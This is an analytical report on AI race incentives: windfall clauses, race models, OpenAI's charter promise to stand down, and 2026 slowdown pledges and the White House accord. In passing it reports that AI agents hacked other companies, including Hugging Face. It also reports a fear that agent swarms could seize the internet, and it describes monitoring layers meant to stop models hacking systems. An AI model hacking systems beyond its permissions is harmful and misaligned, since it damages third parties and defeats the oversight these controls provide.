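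The promise has a low expected cost because a windfall is so unlikely. In one example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company has a 1% chance of earning a windfall by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion a year for ever. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $649 million today, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. They use this low expected cost to argue that American company law would allow directors to sign the clause.

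In return, a company could expect goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that a government would seize its assets. The first nuclear programme provides a precedent. Union Minière, a Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, made so much money from the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

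The promise costs companies little to make, but it is also worth little to their rivals. Even a rival promised the whole $488 billion a year would value that promise at only $649 million today, on the same odds and discount rate. It would have to hold back this year in exchange for money that might arrive in 2060. As a windfall gets closer, the promise becomes more valuable to others and more expensive for the likely winner. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want companies to sign before any of them has a clear prospect of a windfall.

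### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race in which nobody shares the prize, which gives a baseline for judging how sharing might affect safety. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could build a transformative AI system if it took no precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow the company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

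A disaster is worth 0 to every company, and winning without one is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose system works is worth 1 − e, where e is called enmity. A company with an enmity of 0 is as happy to see its rival win as to win itself, while a company with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the leading company is 0.2 ahead in capability. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.3. Overtaking would be worth nearly 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4. The follower then gets 0.2 either way and has no reason to overtake. The race carries a 60% risk of disaster, even though both companies fully understand the danger.

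When companies know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity between companies, e, up to a maximum of 1. The race is therefore more dangerous when the lead is smaller or enmity is greater. More competitors also raise the risk, because the two strongest are then likely to be closer in capability. If e is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average risk of disaster is about 23% with two companies and 45% with five.

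An AI race is often more dangerous when companies know how capable their rivals are than when nobody knows. Sharing test results before bargaining is therefore risky, because if the talks fail, the companies may be left in a more dangerous race.

### What the clause changes

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this model. The winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. How much this matters to the companies depends on what they think of those causes, which the model measures with a number d. If d is 0, a company values the donation as highly as profit, and if d is 1, the donation is worth nothing to it. The pledge has the same effect on safety as reducing enmity from e to

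e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

In the example above, suppose d is 0.2, so that both companies value a dollar given away at 80 cents. Pledges of different sizes then have these effects:

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety level | Expected value to the leader | Expected value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
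| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A pledge of half the prize makes both companies better off, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than the money they give up. The leader does best with a pledge of about 65%, the smallest that removes the risk entirely, and a larger one helps only the follower.

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This addresses an objection that O'Keefe and colleagues took seriously, that investors would move their money to companies that had not signed. It also means that any one competitor can block the clause by refusing to sign.

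Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. If they must decide before they know who is ahead, two companies with an e of 0.5 will pledge the whole prize as long as d is at most about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to about 0.67. Once the companies know their positions, the limit depends on how safe the leader would be without a clause. In the example, the leader will accept a suitable pledge if d is at most 0.71.

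A company whose lead is long enough to take full safety precautions has no reason to sign the clause, because it would give up part of the prize without gaining any safety. The clause therefore appeals most to a leader whose rivals are about to catch up.

Bova and colleagues also asked whether companies would want to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead. They found that companies rarely would, although the leader would want a smaller pledge. In the example, it would try to reduce a 100% pledge to 65%. O'Keefe and colleagues were less optimistic. They expected a likely winner to lose interest in the clause because they treat the money mainly as a cost to the winner, while in the race model the pledge also makes the race safer.

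That benefit ends when the race ends. A winner that has pledged everything gets 0.8 by paying and 1 by keeping the money, and by then there is no rival left to provoke. The model shows that companies may want to stay in the clause during the race, but it doesn't show that the winner will pay afterwards. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, arising here at the end of the race.

### A gift to the world does not pay the rival

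Most of the benefit depends on d being low. A value of 0.2 means that a company would be nearly as happy to see the prize go to charity as to keep it. If d is 1, the formula leaves enmity unchanged, however large the pledge, because the pledge shrinks the value of winning and the value of losing in the same proportion. Overtaking the leader is then as tempting as before.

This is probably too pessimistic, since a company also values surviving the race for reasons unrelated to the winner's profits. A pledge would not reduce that value, so it would narrow the gap between winning and losing even if neither company valued the donations. But the follower still has to hold back, and it receives nothing under the clause for doing so.

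According to *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, managers would probably decide where the donations went, and many technology executives are politically active and disagree with each other. An executive who owns 10% of a company would normally receive 10% of its profits. Under a clause that took half the profits, the same executive would receive 5% and might direct another 50% to favoured causes. Some would prefer this arrangement, and would be even more alarmed by a rival having the same power.

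Suppose, in the race model, that each company pledges half its winnings and values a gift it directs itself as highly as profit, but a gift its rival directs only a fifth as highly. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.4 in the earlier example to about 0.31, so the pledge makes the race more dangerous. Naming the same beneficiaries for every company in advance would avoid this. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes one possible recipient, a body whose assets would belong to all of humanity and fund a basic income, starting with the poorest.

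Companies could also promise a share of their winnings to each other. Suppose the loser of a race gets nothing, neither company values donations, and the leader is again 0.2 ahead. The leader's safety level is 0.2, and no windfall pledge will raise it. But if each company holds a claim to 40% of the other's winnings, the follower has something to lose from a disaster even when it comes second. By the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6. The race is then worth 0.36 to the leader, up from 0.2, and 0.24 to the follower, up from nothing. Claims of 45% would remove the risk.

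Companies could create such claims by exchanging non-voting shares. But the claims would have to be very large, and companies that share profits have less reason to compete on price and quality. The essay on executives lists a similar idea, giving the windfall to investors in all the companies, and adds that it is "probably [an] antitrust violation". A government could grant an exemption, but Washington and Beijing seem much less likely to let each other's companies own nearly half the profits of their AI industries.

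A winner could also guarantee its rivals access to its best models at the price its own customers pay. A company that had lost the race could then stay in business by building products on the winner's technology. This guarantee addresses the fear of being shut out, and it could begin now with existing models, unlike a share of distant profits. But rivals can use the access to learn how to catch up, and a promise of equal treatment is hard to check. The winner could give its own engineers a faster version, or release a model to rivals six months late. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it goes further, because OpenAI would help the leader in exchange for safety.

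### Rewards and penalties while the race is on

A company could also help a careful rival during the race instead of promising it money afterwards. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of reward with penalties for careless rivals. In its model, companies repeatedly choose whether to take precautions, which cost money and slow them down, and they tend to copy whichever approach has earned more. A careless company that suffers a disaster loses everything it has gained.

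Suppose skipping precautions makes a company one and a half times as fast. The companies as a group do better with precautions if the risk of disaster is above about 33%, but when competing, they take precautions only if the risk is above about 78%. Between those two levels, they need another incentive. A careful company can give up some of its own speed either to slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, or to speed up a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff.

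Penalties usually reduced careless behaviour at least as well as rewards did, even when they were a heavy burden to impose. Rewards did better only when they were large and sped up the recipient much more than they slowed the giver. Companies that gave rewards also stayed rare, because careful companies did better if they accepted rewards without giving any. Still, the few that gave rewards helped careful behaviour return after careless companies had taken over.

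If the risk was low, strong penalties suppressed fast work that would have left the companies better off overall. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. But the model assumes that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. If a disaster could harm everyone, too little caution would be a much worse mistake than too much. A reward that works by speeding up a careful rival is also hard to reconcile with pacing.

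Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried to avoid excessive penalties by punishing only companies that promised to be careful and then broke their word. They report socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk they considered in a short race. Nobody has to estimate the risk in advance, since companies choose whether to make the promise. But a company that refuses faces no penalty, and most of the careful strategies in the model involve dropping precautions when the other side will not commit. This is a serious weakness if one holdout could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

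### Sharing between states

Unlike a rival company, a follower state has citizens who could receive some of the donated money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how countries would divide it, and China's share depends heavily on that choice. If the $809 billion from the earlier example were divided equally among everyone in the world, people in China, who make up about 17% of the population, would get about $138 billion. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations received the same amount, China would get about $4 billion. A fund that paid the poorest first might give China very little for years. An American winner would keep $4.2 trillion before tax under any of these rules.

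*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems and sharing the financial proceeds. A share of the proceeds would strengthen a rival more slowly than computing power would, but the leading state would have to keep paying after it no longer feared being overtaken.

A leading state also controls taxes, which a private clause cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxing a windfall would mostly benefit citizens of the company's home country, while the clause could spread the money worldwide. Because the clause is calculated on profit before tax, and American law limits how much a company can deduct for donations, the clause and a high enough tax could together take more than 100% of each extra dollar of profit. A state that offered foreigners a share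 of its companies' AI profits would therefore have to accommodate those payments in its tax law, and later governments would have to keep those provisions in place.

### Collecting from the winner

O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to look for ways out of the clause, and they try to close the obvious ones. The contract would cover the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them, so shifting profits to a tax haven would not help. Selling the AI system to a company outside the clause would not help much either, because the sale price would count as profit. Paying the money out to shareholders first would be illegal if the company could not then meet its obligations.

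The AI researcher Jan Leike thought a winner would still have far too much to gain from escaping the clause. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *jan leike on the windfall clause*, he imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profits, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the clause for a single year. If drafting the clause had cost $10 million, an extravagant sum for a contract that might never matter, the company could outspend its drafters by a million to one. Leike compared this with the McLibel case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners who largely defended themselves and lost, and put the spending ratio even there below a thousand to one.

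As one reader replied, extra spending on lawyers probably helps less and less after a certain point, so the ratio overstates the problem. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the winning company would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might also bribe or threaten officials. Among other protections, they suggest giving the body that distributes the money access to any AI that would help the company in court.

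*The windfall clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law lacks satisfactory remedies when a developer breaks its promise. A court might award damages based on what the promise was worth when the developer signed it. That was very little by design, so breaking the promise would be cheap.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it created a company that was controlled by its original nonprofit but could raise money from investors. The company capped first-round investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this as a precedent for the windfall clause. The clause's threshold, however, depends on the size of the world economy rather than on the amount invested.

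The cap lasted about six years. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. That October OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

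The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but probably much worse in the extreme case that the cap, like the windfall clause, was meant for. Suppose, for illustration, that investors had put in $10 billion on the original terms, so that they could receive at most $1 trillion. If the company eventually had $500 billion to distribute, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the cap, while a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If there were $5 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would have got $4 trillion under the cap, while the stake would bring it $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares added.

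OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns years before any investor had come close to the limit, with the consent of the nonprofit's own board and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It did not have to outspend anyone in court or hide its profits. Neither the public, which the cap was supposed to benefit, nor OpenAI's rivals had a vote on the change. A company that wants to buy rivals' restraint with a share of its future profits would need to make those rivals parties to the contract, so that it could not change the terms without their consent.

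## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do", and to start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned that the last stage of work on AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

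OpenAI's promise binds a company that is losing, whereas the windfall clause would bind whichever company won. The promise requires nothing of the leading company, which could use the time it gained from OpenAI's help to run safety tests or to launch earlier.

### What OpenAI left open

The charter does not say who judges whether a rival is value-aligned. By default OpenAI decides, and it would have to stop competing if it said yes. "Value-aligned" could mean that the rival's managers want AGI to benefit everyone, or that the rival's AI is aligned, which there is no agreed way to establish. Directors could also easily disagree about a rival's values. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for military use, and that OpenAI then signed a deal with the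 Department of War. One director might admire Anthropic's refusal, while another might think a private company should not overrule an elected government.

The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It doesn't specify whose estimate counts, or whether success means building AGI at all or building it first. In a close race, the choice between those two meanings can decide whether the promise applies. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 55% chance. If they work independently and each makes progress at a steady rate, the rival has a 44% chance of getting there first, OpenAI has a 38% chance, and there is an 18% chance that neither succeeds. The rival would therefore meet the condition if success means building AGI at all, but not if it means building it first. OpenAI would also meet the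 easier condition, so if both companies had made this promise, each might have to stop competing and help the other.

A later trigger would make it clearer who was ahead. But a rival one month from AGI would have little time to use anyone's help, or to take the extra precautions that OpenAI's withdrawal was supposed to allow.

OpenAI also didn't specify what assistance it would give. It could lend the rival its safety researchers, or provide computing power, which the rival could use either to study its own models or to train a bigger one. It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to stop doing. It might end work on more powerful models but keep selling existing ones. The charter leaves these details to "case-by-case agreements", so the two companies would have to negotiate them late in the race, with little time and a lot at stake.

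### Why a losing company might stand down

A company could rationally keep such a promise even if the leader paid it nothing. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leading company's safety level is its lead over the next company divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is again 0.5, so losing a race that ends safely is worth half as much as winning. OpenAI is 0.2 behind the leader in capability, and a third company is 0.3 behind. The leader's safety level is then 0.4, and the race is worth 0.2 to OpenAI.

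If OpenAI drops out, the leader only has to stay ahead of the third company, so it can raise its safety level to 0.6. If OpenAI's help also makes the leader 0.1 more capable, the level rises to 0.8. OpenAI can then expect 0.4, twice as much as before.

OpenAI could break its promise and start competing again. Once the leader had slowed down to reach a safety level of 0.6, OpenAI could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.4. That would be worth nearly 0.4 to OpenAI, compared with 0.3 for staying out. A leader that expected this would not slow down. Assistance can solve the problem if it weakens OpenAI enough. If OpenAI hands over chips that make the leader 0.1 more capable and itself 0.1 less capable, competing again is worth no more than staying out.

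The benefit also depends on how far behind the third company is. If it is only 0.22 behind the leader, OpenAI's withdrawal by itself raises the safety level from 0.4 to just 0.44. This smaller gap is probably closer to the real situation, since the leading American developers are so close together.

### An offer from the leader

A leading company could make the opposite offer and reward a follower for standing down. It could give the follower's staff jobs and computing power for safety research, and give its owners shares or a say in decisions. Each part of the offer carries risks for both companies:

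| Offer | Risk to the follower | Risk to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety research | The leader may cut it off once the follower has stopped training its own models | The follower may use it to train a competing model |
| Jobs for the follower's staff | The follower cannot easily rebuild its team if the leader breaks the deal | Staff may learn the leader's methods and take them to a third company |
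| Shares | The leader may lose the race, or issue new shares that dilute the follower's stake | It may give up profits to a company that would have fallen behind anyway |
| A say in decisions | The leader may withhold information or outvote the follower | A former rival may delay launches for reasons unrelated to safety |

The invented example from the discussion of timing shows roughly how large a stake the follower would need in a merger. When the leader had an 80% chance of winning, racing was worth 56 to the leader and 14 to the follower, and an agreement was worth 90 to the two combined. If they merged, both would be better off with the follower holding any stake between about 16% and 38%. If the leader's chance were 60%, the range would be 31% to 53%, so the leader might have to give up control.

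A third developer would make the deal harder to reach. If it kept racing, the merger might reduce the risk of disaster from 30% to only 20%, instead of 10%. The merged company would then be worth 80, even if the third developer had no chance of winning. If the leader had an 80% chance of winning, the range would narrow to between about 18% and 30%.

One advantage of shares over yearly payments is that the follower still owns them after it has lost the ability to race. The follower could also protect itself by leasing its data centres to the leader instead of selling them, so that it could take them back if the leader skipped agreed safety tests. But the leader would be less sure that the follower had left the race, so it might slow down less.

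A leader known for buying out rivals could also attract new companies hoping to be paid to stop. Competition law might block the deal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case against four AI companies that relies on their public statements about slowing down.

### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI, then widely seen as the leading AI company, briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to two people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), the board asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies, and he declined both. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* described the proposed merger as part of the effort to persuade Amodei to take over.

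Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who sat on the board at the time, gave a somewhat different account under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he describes the proposal as coming from Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, though he does not know whether his fellow director Helen Toner contacted Anthropic or Anthropic contacted her. He remembers a call in which Amodei and others from Anthropic were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and he does not know what these were. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalls the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, and says the talks lasted "extremely briefly".

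In a public reply quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, Toner says she did not arrange the call and disagrees with Sutskever's recollection that other directors supported a merger. Both directors therefore accept that a call took place. In her testimony, Toner called Amodei's possible appointment "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*.

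Sutskever's account of the talks does not mention the charter's promise, and the board seems to have been looking for a new chief executive rather than a way to slow the race. The episode still suggests that a board would struggle to keep such a promise and hand the company's work to a competitor, since this board could not replace its chief executive. According to Sutskever, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it could be consistent. Later that week the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman.

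### The promise after the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new corporate structure without mentioning the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes before agreeing not to object. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the plan, quotes a Delaware official who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

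OpenAI's promise has little legal force. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The memorandum does not mention the promise to stop and assist, or appoint anyone to apply it. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise would need to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to bind it legally, and it isn't there. A court in San Francisco can settle disputes under the memorandum, but the only parties are OpenAI and the Attorney General, so a rival that thought it qualified for help probably could not sue.

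Desmarais reports that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is closer to a shared pause than to one company's withdrawal. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes a broader shift in emphasis from the long-term risks of AGI to AI's current effects on society.

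The old charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, with the promise intact. Removing the charter could breach the agreement with California, so its presence online is weak evidence that OpenAI still intends to keep the promise.

### Whether OpenAI should already have stood down

Some critics think a rival already meets the charter's conditions. FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises the argument that Anthropic fits the charter's description because its culture and technical approach put more weight on safety than OpenAI's do. Critics can also cite Altman's forecasts. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. From January 2027, the rest of that term falls within the charter's two-year window.

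But Altman's forecast was about AGI from any developer. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build it by then, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are equally likely to be first. Anthropic's chance of being first is then at most 30%. The phrase "before we do" suggests that Anthropic has to be ahead of OpenAI, though the trigger would still be met if Anthropic only had to build AGI within the two years.

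OpenAI could also reply that Anthropic is racing as hard as anyone. In June 2026 the two companies filed to go public within about a week of each other, with Anthropic first, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

A more principled objection is that the promise would concentrate power. If OpenAI helped its strongest rival win, one company could end up controlling AGI, and the charter also commits OpenAI to avoid undue concentrations of power. Desmarais quotes Altman's more recent view that the solution is "for no one to have the ring". The objection is serious, particularly if no outsider could hold the winner to its promises. But spreading AGI among several competitors does not remove the danger of a race. Whether OpenAI should help its rival depends on how likely a disaster is and how far anyone could trust the winner, and OpenAI has a large financial interest in concluding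 that it should keep competing.

### What the promise could do without a judge

The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI would be the obvious judge, but it is not very independent. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, all but two of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain warns that the nonprofit's right to extra shares if OpenAI's share price soars could make it favour speed over caution.

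Directors may not know enough to judge, either. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. To compare OpenAI with a rival, directors would also need to see the rival's unreleased work, which the rival has good reason to hide from a competitor.

The promise could still help a board that wanted to keep it. Under the California agreement, the company's directors may consider only its mission when deciding safety and security matters, so they could cite the charter to shareholders who objected if the company stopped competing. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The nonprofit would have to approve any sale of major assets to a rival and give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.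 None of these rules would force an unwilling board to assist anyone.

This makes the promise of little use to a leading company deciding how much time to spend on safety, because the company cannot count on OpenAI to stay out of the race. Daily Sabah reports that when OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman told employees to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. This did not break the promise, because a chatbot was not AGI, but it suggests why a leader might expect OpenAI to speed up when it risks falling behind.

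A stronger promise would name outside judges with access to both companies and commit a fixed amount of OpenAI's computing power under a contract the rival could enforce. OpenAI would have given up fairly little by agreeing to this in 2018, when it was a nonprofit research organisation. By June 2026 it was seeking a stock market valuation of about $1 trillion, and its new investors would be paying largely for its chance of winning.

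## Slowdown pledges among American AI companies in 2026

OpenAI's charter promise applies only when a rival is close to winning. In 2026 Anthropic, arguably the leading company, slowed some of its own work while the race was still open and hoped that its competitors would follow. Amodei calls this approach a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He thinks the leading company can influence its rivals most in this way, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

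Anthropic asked for nothing in return for most of what it did. An earlier pledge, made in June, applied only if every rival slowed down too. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival would never slow down. The later pledges had no such condition, so a rival could ignore them without losing anything.

### The July letter and the September essay

The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but it did not commit anyone to slow down. But its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta, so each company could see that people near the top of its rivals shared the worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote in the statement that he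 signed to help establish "common knowledge". He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that this was necessary because AI was speeding up work on its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies in July, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

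He proposed three steps. The first was the embedded evaluators, who would work inside each company much as government supervisors do in some banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which was the one step it could take alone.

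OpenAI matched that step within days. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

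A company can fairly easily match a rival's pledge to admit evaluators. Evaluators take up staff time and may see trade secrets, but the company can admit them without delaying any models.

### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. On the 29th, however, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now runs xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

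- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and in particular makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The companies also did not choose a common auditor or testing method, so two of them could pass their audits while meeting very different standards. They agreed to meet regularly to work on shared standards.

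The companies did not set dates until 3 December, when they met the government's AI task force. According to the White House's list, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to" have its board committee meet. The signatories took two months to agree on start dates, but the accord included Meta and Nvidia, which Amodei and Altman's earlier exchange of promises had not.

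### What Anthropic gave up

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) against theft and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over a hundred more. Smaller research projects continued. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold.

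If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American rival, it would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At double speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did the year before.

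Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Anthropic had already mentioned it as a business risk in its stock market listing documents on 26 October. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November, so the products it would sell that quarter arrived on time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

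Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

A fixed wait slows development more as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation of models and needs the newest one to begin the next. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. If AI then cut the 120 days to ten, the company could still produce 15 generations a year with the shorter wait, but only three or four with the longer one. In practice, the company can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the slowdown would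 be smaller.

### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. They propose limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Society could revise these limits as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

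They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text and splits it into pieces the same way. Perplexity is also a poor measure of skills that a model acquires later in training, such as using software tools, which is probably why OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

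OpenAI had meanwhile published its own perplexity results over time, which it considers commercially sensitive. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The main commitments of the year compare as follows:

| Commitment | Did it depend on rivals? | Who matched it? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | OpenAI | At work, but with less access than promised, according to Zvi |
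| OpenAI's September pause | No | Anthropic's delay was similar but narrower | OpenAI reports that it took place |
| Controls and audits under the accord | Six companies signed together | All six | First deadline at the end of the month |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | No | No rival publicly | Under way, by Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | No rival publicly | On trial |
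| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Yes, they require shared standards | Amodei wants similar thresholds in law | A proposal |

### How a coordinated pause would work

Altman and Brockman want standards that do not put the more cautious company at a disadvantage. Alaga and Schuett (2023) had already designed a scheme with this aim in *Coordinated Pausing*. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told and pause their own related work. The developers then study the danger and take precautions, and work resumes only once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

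If a test showed that one company's new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, that company and its rivals would all stop training larger models, including rivals whose models were too weak to fail the test. A company that found a danger could therefore report it without falling behind.

Under a threshold like OpenAI's, if the leader had to stop for four months to prove that its safeguards worked, a follower three months behind could catch up before having to stop too. Under a coordinated pause, the follower would still be three months behind at the end. The leader should prefer the pause and the follower the threshold, so they have something to bargain over. A coordinated pause also gives the leader a reason to test its models less rigorously, while the follower might welcome a failed test.

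Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or all use a single auditor and agree to pause if any model fails. A law could also require them to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett find the scheme promising but see antitrust law as a major obstacle.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts hold some agreements between competitors illegal, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering whether they did any good. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

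If three AI companies agreed not to release better models before June, customers would go without products that competition would have given them. A court could see this as an agreement to limit output, like three steelmakers each agreeing to shut a furnace. A joint pause in training might not affect today's products, but it would restrict competition to develop the next ones.

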